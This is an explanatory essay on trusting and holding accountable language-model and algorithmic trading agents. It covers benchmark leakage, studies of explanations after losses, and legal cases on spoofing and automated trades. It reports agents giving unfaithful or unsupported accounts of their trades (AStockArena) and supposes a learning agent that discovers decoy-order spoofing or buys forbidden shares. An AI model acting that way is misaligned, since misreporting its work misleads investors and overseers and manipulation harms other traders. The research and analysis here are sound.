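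The account shows the same loss whatever the cause, so only records from the time of the trade can show which causes were responsible. Causes can also combine, as when a model with no real edge buys a share it wasn't allowed to buy. A losing firm has more reason to blame bad luck than anything else, and since that explanation is often true, an investor can't dismiss it.

Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, suffered an extreme case of faulty implementation. On 1 August 2012, its software placed millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

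*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a case brief by Feldman, describes the error. Knight used a program that received large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the market to fill them. When the firm changed the program, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. The old code had once included a feature that stopped the child orders when the parent order was complete, but Knight had since moved that feature without retesting the old code.

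The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises American securities markets, found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards against such orders and did not adequately review its controls. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013). The disaster did not depend on a bad forecast for any share, and a full account of why Knight's customers wanted to trade would not have helped anyone find the fault.

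### Judging a decision after its result

People who know how a decision turned out find it hard to ignore the result when judging the decision's quality. This is called outcome bias. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 in experiments with students. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of the patients who have it. The students rated the decision as better when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that the patient had died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions. When asked, students said that the outcome shouldn't count.

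Baron and Hershey also used gambles, which are closer to trading. Students thought less of a choice if the option the gambler had turned down would have paid well. An investor is likely to judge the Norvik purchase more harshly after seeing that Selby, the share the agent passed over, rose 10% that week, although Selby's rise is almost no evidence of how good Monday's decision was.

The students had all the information that the decision-maker had, so the outcome could add no evidence about the quality of the decision. Real reviewers usually have less information than the agent had, so for them a loss is some evidence of a bad decision. The ratio of 1.04 is a guide to how strong that evidence is, and reviewers are biased when they treat it as much stronger.

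Hindsight also distorts people's judgment of how predictable a result was. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who had learned how a historical conflict ended thought that ending had been more likely than people who hadn't learned it did. After Friday, Norvik's price rise may look like a bubble that anyone could have spotted on Monday.

A good result can also hide a bad decision. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had 13 language models trade Chinese shares in real time and checked whether the agent had reported each trade faithfully, whether the available evidence supported it, and whether it was consistent with the state of the account. Of the 1,070 points at which an agent traded, 73% failed at least one of these checks, most often for lack of evidence. Returns alone would not have revealed these failures, whose rate ranged from 52% for the best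 model to 91% for the worst.

### How language-model agents have performed

Developers usually test language-model agents on past prices, but the underlying model may have learned from text that describes what those prices did next. This hindsight is a kind of look-ahead bias, the use of information in a test that nobody had at the time. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer.

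Careless handling of dates has a similar effect. A headline that appears at 16:05 carries the same date as the 16:00 closing price, so a test that matches news to prices by date lets the agent trade on the news before it is out. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and sells short after bad news. It earned 0.32% per trade with this error and lost 0.07% without it. Only 50 of the 80 tested systems in the survey by Xia and colleagues came with a report of how the developers had kept earlier and later data apart.

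In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of the agents' apparent skill depends on such leaks. They ran five published designs, including FinMem, on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded a technology-heavy set of large American shares in the middle of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024. The market rose by 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later one, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

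The two periods may have differed in other ways, but another of the researchers' experiments also points to memory. When they altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing past prices with random ones, between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same, depending on the agent. The good news does not explain an agent's purchase of Norvik if the agent would have bought it anyway.

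Longer tests have also been discouraging. Li, Kim and colleagues built a testing system called FINSABER and used it to run FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. They included shares that later disappeared from the market to avoid survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that lasted. When the system picked shares at random, holding them gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem, even though any leaked knowledge of the period should have helped the agents. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha, which is the return left after subtracting what the agent earned from exposure to the market. Both were too cautious in strongly rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones.

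Those tests used models that are now old. Wang's benchmark, from November 2026, covers 91 runs of six newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each agent started with $100,000 and made decisions every five trading days, using only news that had already appeared. The runs covered the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and 2026 up to 11 November. No run had a significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year, with an interval that barely included zero. Of the 9,101 decisions to buy or sell, 50% beat the market over the next five days.

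Luck also made it hard to rank the models. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. None of the six models was among the largest, and the prompts did not suggest a trading strategy, so a stronger model, or one given better signals, might do better.

Live trading removes the look-ahead problem, but the records are short. In the autumn of 2025, a contest called Alpha Arena gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. By 27 October, two of them had more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, the blogger magnusross (2025) simulated random trading with similar borrowing and found that it did as well as the best model about 10% of the time. The market then turned, and by the end of the contest on 3 November, four of the six models had lost money,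 according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The winner, Qwen3 Max, finished with $12,231, and GPT-5 finished with $4,126.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers far more agents. In one fleet, 3,505 agents traded their users' real money in speculative crypto tokens for 21 days, paying a 2.3% fee on each swap, and only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit. In a later fleet, which traded mostly pretend money at live prices, 41% of completed trades over four days in August made money, compared with 50% for small traders on the same exchange. Those traders came from a leaderboard and may have been better than average, but the pretend accounts left out some trading costs, which made the agents' results look better.

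### When results are enough

A firm can often judge an agent that makes thousands of small, similar trades a day by its total results alone. Barton and colleagues found a serious flaw in their second fleet this way, using 6,400 closed positions and no explanation for any of them. The agents typically borrowed to take positions five times the money they put up, in calm and turbulent markets alike. The median result worsened from a loss of 0.1% in the calmest conditions to a loss of 1% in the most turbulent.

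But 2,500 trades count as 2,500 pieces of evidence only if they are independent. If the results of any two trades have a correlation of ρ, then n trades tell the firm as much about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 2,500 trades are worth 96. Trades that follow the same signal in the same hour may well be more closely related than that, and in August 2007 portfolios of several hundred shares lost money together.

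A fund that makes only 20 large purchases a year would need 125 years to reach 2,500.

Totals can also mislead when large losses are rare. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 on 99 trades in 100 and loses $150,000 on the other, as it might by selling insurance against market crashes. It loses $510 per trade on average, yet it has a 61% chance of winning its first 50 trades in a row. Someone who looked at what the agent was selling could have seen the danger on the first day.

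Past results also depend on the market conditions and software that produced them. Khandani and Lo's strategy had made money on average, before costs, in every year since 1995, but that record was little help in predicting how it would perform in a week when many funds with similar holdings had to sell at once. Knight's earlier trading likewise gave no indication of what would happen when a server had the wrong code on it. An agent can also make money for years while buying shares that its investors have forbidden, and they will discover this only by examining individual trades.

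## Whether explanations make trust better founded

After Friday's loss, an investor in the fund that bought Norvik has to decide whether to leave the rest of the money with the agent. According to step 3 of the argument, the investor can decide well only by seeing what the purchase was based on. Psychologists and economists have tested how people respond when an algorithm makes mistakes and whether explanations improve their judgment.

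### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. *The Relationship Between Performance and Trust in AI in E-Finance* describes it as expecting someone or something to help with one's goals while uncertain and open to harm. Trustworthiness is a quality of the person or system being trusted, and the same study divides it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving $500,000 in an account that an agent controls.

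People can rely on an agent without trusting it, for example because their employer chose the pension fund that uses it. They can also trust an agent that doesn't deserve it, or trust it for the wrong reason. *Trust and Delegated Investing* (Germann, Loos and Weber, 2018) had participants play a game in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Participants then invested through money managers, whose trustworthiness was measured by how much they had returned in the game. Investors took substantially more risk with the more trustworthy managers. But returning money in a game shows only honesty, and an honest manager may know nothing about shares.

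Trust in a system is calibrated when people rely on it more if it is more reliable and less if it is less reliable. By this standard, more trust is not always better. Suppose that after a loss, 60% of investors stay with a sound agent and 40% stay with a broken one. If explanations raise these figures to 80% and 60%, the firm keeps more clients, but the clients are no better at telling the two agents apart. If the figures instead move to 80% and 20%, trust is better founded because clients are better at telling which agent is sound.

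### What an explanation has to do after a loss

Investors may panic and abandon a sound agent after an unlucky loss, or complacently keep a defective one because they blame its loss on bad luck. Defenders of explanations hope that explanations will prevent both mistakes by showing whether bad luck or a defect caused the loss.

A small calculation shows what this requires. Suppose the investor thought before the trade that there was a 10% chance that the agent was broken, and that a broken agent loses on 80% of its trades and a sound one on 48%. After the loss on Norvik, the chance that the agent is broken is

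(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.48) ≈ 16%

The firm now explains the purchase, and the investor checks the explanation for a fault, such as the agent having relied on good news about another company. Suppose the investor would find a fault in 90% of cases if the agent were broken, and would mistakenly find one in 5% of cases if it were sound. Finding a fault then raises the probability that the agent is broken from 16% to 77%, and finding none lowers it to 2%. The investor therefore has good reason to leave after finding a fault and to stay otherwise.

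But if the firm would have given the same reassuring account in either case, the chance remains 16%, however clear and detailed the account is. An explanation makes trust better founded only if it would have been different for a faulty agent. Whether it does so depends partly on whether explanations are true, a technical question, and partly on whether people notice the difference. An experiment can test whether people notice only if some participants are dealing with a system that is wrong.

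### How people react to an algorithm's mistakes

There is good evidence that people can panic. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, each with between 206 and 1,036 participants. Participants forecast how well business students had done, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in every experiment, and in the airline task the human forecasts had nearly twice as much error.

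In four of the experiments, only some participants saw how well the model performed before they chose. Those who had watched both the model and a person make forecasts were less likely to choose the model than those who had not seen it perform, even though 83% of those who watched both had seen the model do better. The effect was small to moderate, with correlations from 0.12 to 0.38. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it in all four experiments, but seeing the person's larger mistakes significantly lowered confidence in the person in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance to use a superior algorithm "algorithm aversion".

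Investors may be less prone to punish an algorithm's mistakes more than a human's. In a laboratory experiment in Mannheim, 102 people, mostly students, chose ten times whether a human fund manager or an algorithm would invest for them. The manager was whichever participant in the session had scored best on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy. Both the manager and the algorithm repeatedly chose between a safe bond and a risky share, and even a perfectly informed investor would have picked the worse one 30% of the time. When the fees were equal, 56% of the investors started with the algorithm. That proportion fell to 44% around the middle of the experiment but reached 63% by the end, as the algorithm's slightly better results accumulated. The investors did not punish the algorithm's mistakes significantly more than the manager's.

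However, the investors were poor at separating skill from luck. They could watch every decision and had what they needed to judge whether it was sensible at the time, but their choices followed the part of past returns due to luck. The part due to skill had no detectable effect. This is a problem for step 3, because it suggests that people can have good evidence about a decision and still judge it by its outcome. But the investors saw what the algorithm had chosen, not why, and an explanation might have drawn their attention to the decision itself.

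Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, also found that results matter most. In their three-week experiment on an artificial stock market, whether people adopted a trading algorithm depended mainly on how their own trading results compared with those it had achieved for them.

Recent work suggests that people may even trust algorithms more than human experts at first. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, gave identical recommendations to 189 Korean adults who had invested in funds. Participants who believed the advice came from an algorithm rated their trust at 4.79 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.44 for those who believed it came from human experts.

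Methods other than explanation can keep people from abandoning a good algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A fund could similarly let investors adjust the size of the agent's positions within narrow limits. Those investors would probably be calmer after the Norvik loss, but they would not understand its cause any better.

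### Explanations offered to investors

Ben David, Resheff and Tron (*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, 2021) tested whether explanations reduce panic. Their 449 participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for two weeks of game time and could earn small amounts of real money. After a few days, an adviser began suggesting how many cups to make. Its advice was perfect until day 7, when it recommended ten cups and nobody bought any.

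Every group received the same advice. One group saw only the algorithm's recommendation. Another read that the recommendation was based on several years of data from lemonade stands, the player's previous sales and market demand. A third read that it was based on data from lemonade stands and had 90% certainty. On the day after the failure, the share of players who took the advice fell by 41% in the group without an explanation, 16% in the group that saw the list of inputs, and 21% in the group that saw the stated certainty. The difference between each of the last two groups and the group without an explanation was only just statistically significant.

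Staying was the right decision in this game, because the adviser went back to giving accurate advice. But the list of inputs contained no information about what had gone wrong on day 7. The list would have been the same if the adviser had developed a permanent fault, so it gave players no better reason to stay. The stated certainty was more useful, because someone who expects one failure in ten has reason not to treat the first failure as a sign of a defect, provided the figure is correct.

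Explanations also raised the price that players offered for further advice. Those who had received any of the explanations offered 1.77 coins on average, and those who had received none offered 1.01. A firm that sells advice therefore has a commercial reason to attach explanations to its agent's trades, whether or not they help investors judge the agent.

Han and Ko's second experiment was closer to the situation after the Norvik loss. They had 294 Korean adults imagine using a financial adviser over three rounds. In the second round, about two thirds learned that the recommended fund had lost money. Their trust fell sharply compared with that of people whose adviser had done well, and this difference accounted for about 14% of the variation in how trust changed over the rounds. Half of those who had seen a loss then received an explanation that attributed the loss to factors such as a decline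 in biotechnology shares, global interest rates and a lack of diversification.

Han and Ko report that trust recovered significantly more in the group that received the explanation. Yet the two groups ended at almost the same level, 4.75 with an explanation and 4.73 without. The larger recovery therefore seems to reflect a deeper fall in the second round, before anyone had received an explanation. Trust in both groups also ended higher than it started, so much of the recovery may have come from another round with the adviser. People with more financial knowledge reacted more strongly to the loss and recovered more afterwards. The experiment recorded only what people said about imaginary money, and it did not include a defective adviser that they should have abandoned.

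The best evidence from real investors is less favourable. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomised trial at a leading French robo-adviser, an online service that recommends portfolios automatically. The service gave each client a risk score from 2 to 10, where 10 meant investing only in shares. Some clients also saw a chart showing how heavily factors such as investment horizon and attitude to risk typically counted for people with that score. Across 4,645 savings contracts, clients accepted the recommended score in 55.26% of cases with the chart and 54.63% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the size of the two groups, the true effect is probably between a fall of two percentage points and a rise of three and a half.

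The chart came from the formula the service actually used, so an inaccurate explanation can't account for the result. Many clients seem to have already known what they wanted. Of the 2,093 times clients changed the score, 1,645 were to choose a riskier portfolio, many all the way to 10. Clients on phones were considerably more likely to accept the recommendation than those on computers, and first-time users more likely than returning ones.

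This trial is strong evidence that a general explanation at sign-up does little to persuade investors. It is weaker evidence about explanations given after a loss, when people may pay more attention. The chart described a typical client with the same score, so it told clients little about how the service had reached their own score. Because Boulu-Reshef and colleagues measured acceptance, a large increase in it would not have shown that clients had become better at recognising a bad recommendation.

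### When the system is wrong

Several experiments outside investing did include wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the sentiment of product reviews and to answer questions from a law school admission test. Participants had help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, and in some conditions it explained its answers. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In the earlier example, such explanations would have raised both percentages and left investors no better at telling the agents apart.

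A readable model can have a similar drawback. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its result. People who saw a formula with few inputs were better at predicting its results, so they had understood it. But seeing the formula made people worse at noticing and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

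The same could happen with Norvik. An investor who sees that the forecast is 0.5% times momentum plus 0.3% times news can check that this comes to 1.3%, but the calculation may distract them from asking whether the news was about Norvik.

This question matters more with language models, because they can produce a fluent explanation for any answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with the help of a model that was sometimes wrong. When the model's answer was right and came with an explanation but no sources, people gave the same answer 78.2% of the time, more often than when they saw the answer alone. When it was wrong, people who read an explanation answered correctly only 17.2% of the time, less often than people who didn't read one. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to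 ask a follow-up question. An investor who reads a well-written paragraph about Norvik may therefore stop asking questions too early.

The same experiment suggests a partial remedy. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions both give the reader something to check. If the agent's explanation linked to the favourable reports, the investor could open one and find that it was about a shipping company. Such an explanation would have been different if the data had been sound.

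Research on trading agents has barely addressed this question. In a master's dissertation, *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading*, Portelli (2026) trained reinforcement-learning agents to trade shares in large American companies and used language models to turn charts of the agents' behaviour into written explanations. Twelve people with varying trading experience found the combination of charts and text clear, helpful and moderately trustworthy. Their opinions don't show whether they would have stopped relying on a faulty agent.

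Delegation doesn't always make people complacent. Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* describes data on more than 18,000 subscribers to a robo-advice service at 770 French firms. After signing up, they logged in more often, spent more time on the platform and adjusted their portfolios more. But this service sends alerts and leaves each decision to the investor, which gives people reasons to check their portfolios. A fully autonomous agent removes those reasons. In the lemonade game, players could eventually let the adviser decide for them without seeing its recommendation. On the first day they had this option, 94% either followed the adviser's recommendation or let it decide, only four days after its disastrous mistake.

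Overall, these experiments support a narrower version of step 3. People who rely on an agent need evidence that would expose a fault, which an explanation may or may not contain. There is little support for the common assumption that any explanation improves judgment, and the results for wrong answers are direct evidence against it.

### Funds that explain almost nothing

Some very successful investors seem to do without explanations. The American investment firm Renaissance Technologies is secretive about how its models choose trades. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman estimated in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that its Medallion fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39% after them. Luck is unlikely to explain results that good over 30 years. If investors can reasonably trust Medallion on its record, they apparently don't need to know why it bought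 a particular share.

But Medallion's investors are a poor example of people who trust a system without seeing the reasons for its decisions. The fund has long managed money almost exclusively for the firm's current and former staff. Many of them built the models or work beside the people who did, and can find out far more about a bad week than an outside client could.

Renaissance's outside clients are a better example. They invest in separate funds, which trade differently from Medallion and have much weaker records. In 2020 the largest of these funds lost about a fifth of its value while Medallion made a large profit, and clients withdrew billions of dollars over the following months. Those clients had accepted the secrecy for years, so a reputation can attract money and hold it for a long time. After the loss, though, they had little way to tell whether the models had failed or the year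 was merely unusual, so some may have withdrawn wisely and others out of panic.

Secretive funds also cite aligned incentives as a reason to trust them. Managers who invest their own money in the fund lose when their clients lose. For example, a trade might have an equal chance of gaining or losing $30,000, in a fund whose managers keep 20% of clients' gains. Managers with no money in the fund receive $6,000 if the trade succeeds and lose nothing if it fails, so they profit on average even though the fund's average gain is zero. Managers who own half the fund gain $18,000 if the trade succeeds ($15,000 on their own half and $3,000 in fees) and lose $15,000 if it fails. They would still accept this trade, but they would reject it if the possible loss were $40,000, because their share of that loss would be $20,000, more than the $18,000 they could gain.

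Shared losses therefore discourage reckless trades without removing the temptation completely. They also give the managers a strong reason to look for defects on the clients' behalf. This works only if the managers can find the defects, because managers who sincerely believe in a worthless model will lose their own savings along with everyone else's.

A large institution can combine these substitutes with others. It can question the fund's staff, pay specialists to examine the controls, and negotiate the right to see positions. It can also spread its money evenly over 20 funds, so that a hidden defect in one costs it at most 5% of the total. An explanation of each trade may add little for such an investor, or for a trading firm whose own agent makes thousands of small trades a day.

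Private investors who hand an account to a language-model agent have far fewer substitutes for explanations. The agent may have only a few months of results, while recognising a small edge takes many years of them, and a record from before the last model update may describe a different system. The company that supplies the agent may earn money from subscriptions or trading volume even when its clients lose. These investors can leave whenever they like, but that freedom doesn't help them judge when they should. Their best protection may be to limit how much the agent can lose, which works whether or not they understand its trades.

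Other investors are responsible for money that isn't theirs. The trustees of a pension fund may have been right to keep an agent because of its record. But if it then loses heavily, the members, who can't simply move their pensions elsewhere, will want more of an explanation than its past success.

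## Who must answer for a trade made by a machine

When a trade loses money, the pension fund's members, like a court or a supervisor, want to know whether anyone acted wrongly and, if so, what should happen next. Step 3 of the argument is that they need to see what the decision was based on. Whether that is true depends on what accountability involves and whose decisions they are judging.

### The parts of accountability

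In a widely used 2007 definition, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor has to answer. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Each part is relevant to the Norvik case.

| Part | In the Norvik case | What happens without it |
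|---|---|---|
| Actor | The firm that runs the agent, and the managers it has named as responsible | The investor has nobody to ask |
| Forum | The investor, a supervisor or a court | The firm answers only to itself |
| Account | Monday's data, the 1.3% forecast, the $500,000 limit, and why the firm thought them good enough | The forum has only the $30,000 loss to go on |
| Questions | Did anyone check that the news was about Norvik? | The firm chooses what to reveal |
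| Judgment | The loss was bad luck, or the firm was careless | The dispute stays open |
| Consequences | A refund, a fine, a lost client or a ban | The firm can admit fault and carry on as before |

A fund that publishes a paragraph about every trade is transparent, but it is accountable only if someone can question the paragraph and act on the answer.

The agent can supply much of the account, including the scores, the forecast and perhaps a stated rationale, but it can't be the actor who answers for the trade. Nobody can sue a robot, as Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* points out, and the agent has no money to repay the investor. Switching it off may prevent further losses but punishes nobody. The agent also didn't decide that a system like itself should control half a million dollars.

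Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that they could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but the airline's policy allowed claims only beforehand. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. According to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), a Canadian tribunal found this suggestion remarkable, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but a firm whose software places trades seems to have no better excuse than Air Canada had.

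The firm has the money, but a forum usually wants named people to answer as well. If the good news about Norvik was actually about a shipping company, the news service made the first mistake, an engineer may have left out a check on company names, and a manager approved the agent for live trading. Each can truthfully say that the others contributed, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Naming an owner for the agent in advance gives the forum someone who must find out who was at fault and answer questions about it.

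### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines undermine this arrangement. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do after it has learned, and the machine itself can't bear responsibility. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm the machines do.

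Norvik seems to fit. If a reinforcement-learning agent bought the shares under a policy that no programmer wrote and no manager could have foreseen, blaming the programmer for this particular purchase would be unfair.

But people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing the particular form it takes. The owner of an aggressive dog knows that it may bite someone, though not whom. A manager who puts an untested agent in charge of $500,000 knows that it may buy something foolish, even if the manager never thinks of Norvik. On this view, the decision that needs justifying is the one people made to run the agent with those limits and after those tests.

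Responsibility also covers more than blame. A firm can owe its investor an explanation and redress even if nobody there did anything wrong, just as a shop owes a refund for a kettle it had no reason to think was faulty. Philosophers who deny that there is a responsibility gap often rely on this distinction. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci took a middle position in 2021, splitting the supposed gap into several. One concerns culpability, and others concern whether people can still understand and explain the conduct they are responsible for. A firm that accepts blame in advance may close the culpability gap but leave the others open.

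Some cases remain in which everyone took reasonable care and the agent still did harm. It isn't obvious that these cases are a problem, since nobody looks for a gap in responsibility when lightning hits a well-built house. The worry is more serious if firms can create such cases at will, by using agents they don't understand and then claiming that they could not have foreseen the result.

### A price that nobody expected anyone to pay

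Courts have already had to decide whose state of mind counts when two programs trade with each other. The leading judgment is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, placing most of the standing orders to buy and sell. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update its quoting program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin, so the existing orders dwindled over six days.

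The trading firm B2C2 used a program that calculated its prices from the orders on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, in case there were ever too few orders to calculate from. On 19 April, the shortage of orders caused Quoine's system to flag two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was now B2C2's fallback price. The customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

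Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake. In Singapore, that defence requires one side to be mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side to know about the mistake. But no human on either side knew about the trades when they happened.

The majority held that, for deterministic programs, a court should look at what the programmer knew from the writing of the code until the trade. The question was therefore whether Boonen wrote the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and in order to take advantage of the mistake. Commentators had objected that no programmer could know of a mistake that had not yet happened. The judges answered that "programmers are not expected to be prophets", and that it was enough for the programmer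 to have had that type of mistake in mind.

Everyone agreed on what the programs had done, so the case depended on Boonen's reasons. Boonen testified that the program would stop working if it ever lacked a price. He had cut the fallback price from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that the main purpose was to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that Boonen thought such a trade unlikely. The judge called the design opportunistic but not sinister. Boonen had also changed the code on 13 April, the day of Quoine's error. A log of changes alone would have looked suspicious, but the judge accepted that the timing was a coincidence. Quoine lost on the contract claim. The majority added that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

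Lord Mance, dissenting, described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and thought it artificial to ask what Boonen had expected long before the trades. In his view, the better test was whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen had seen it, and emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

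The majority's approach is hard to extend to agents that learn. The Singapore Court of Appeal defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, and equated this with doing just what its programmer told it to do. But a trained neural network may always give the same output for the same input even though no programmer decided what that output should be. If asked why it offered ether at 10 bitcoin, its programmer might only be able to explain how it was trained. The trial judge had left this question open, expecting the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own. Mance's test would be easier to apply to learning agents, because it depends on how the trade looks to an informed person and not on anyone's reasons for writing the code.

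### Proving what a program was for

In criminal cases the programmer's evidence can matter even more. Spoofing, a crime in American futures markets since 2010, means placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before anyone trades against it, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how a trader used two programs to spoof over about ten weeks in 2011.

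Coscia's software first placed a small order to sell copper futures at slightly above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at rising prices, so that demand appeared to be growing. The price rose, the small order was filled, and the software cancelled the large ones. It then did the same in reverse to buy the contracts back at a lower price. Each round took about two thirds of a second, and Coscia made $1.4 million by repeating it tens of thousands of times.

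Cancelling orders is not a crime. Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and said that his large orders were real and anyone could have accepted them. The prosecution therefore had to prove what he intended when he placed them, and it had several kinds of evidence.

- The code cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually some milliseconds), when one of them was partly filled, or when the small order was completely filled.
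- Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and would "pump" the market.
- On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of the small orders and 0.08% of the large ones.

Coscia's own account was much weaker. Asked in an earlier deposition why the software cancelled large orders that were about to be filled, but not small ones, Coscia replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial Coscia added that the large orders carried more risk and that the reason had seemed like common sense. The jury convicted, and the judge sentenced Coscia to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld the verdict, saying that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing but that all of it together was enough. A lawful trader may cancel an order because something happens later, whereas Coscia had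 never meant the large orders to trade.

In August 2025, the same court ruled against three former JPMorgan traders, confirming that spoofing can also count as fraud (Quinn Emanuel, *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*).

### Manipulation that nobody chose

Suppose a learning agent, rewarded for buying Norvik cheaply, finds Coscia's method by itself. FMSB regards this as possible in principle. Nobody told the agent to place decoy orders, and its code contains no cancellation rule that a prosecutor could cite. The fill rates might look exactly like Coscia's, but they would no longer be evidence that a person planned the decoys.

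Autonomous agents pose a serious difficulty for American spoofing law because the offence requires an intention to cancel the order at the moment of placing it. The American futures regulator said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough. Even if one says that the agent "intended" to cancel, since its policy made cancellation nearly certain and cancelling served its reward, the criminal law punishes people and companies and would still have to attribute the agent's aim to one of them.

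The firm's later knowledge may supply the missing intent. In *Quoine*, the judges considered knowledge gained up to the time of the trade, because someone might discover a mistake after writing the program and let it run in order to profit. They also treated deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge. *Quoine* was a contract case, but its reasoning applies quite naturally here. If the firm's surveillance staff see the pattern on Tuesday and the agent is still trading the same way on Friday, a person has chosen to let it continue.

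This doesn't help if nobody noticed. The lawyer Yavar Bathaee proposed in 2018 that courts relax their tests of intent and causation when a system is opaque or works without supervision, and keep the usual tests when people supervise it or can see how it works. A firm would gain nothing by staying ignorant. The European Union's main rule on market manipulation avoids much of the problem by covering orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals, whatever the trader meant. Such a rule suits fines and orders to stop the conduct, but it would be a poor basis for imprisoning an engineer who had tested the agent carefully and missed something.

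Explaining the agent's behaviour would still be useful in all of these cases. If the engineers can show that the reward made fake orders profitable and that an ordinary simulation would have revealed this, they have found a human failure that a court can judge.

### When an investor blames the machine

Most investors who lose money care less about manipulation than about whether they got the system they paid for. Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong property investor, wanted a fund that traded without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. In 2017 Li's company, VWM, gave Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, an account to manage. A supercomputer called K1 was to process live news and social media, predict market sentiment and generate every trading signal. *AI-powered investments* (Simmons & Simmons, 2019), written after a review of both sides' court filings, reports that the account's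 notional size reached $2.5 billion. The account lost about $22 million, including $20 million on 14 February 2018.

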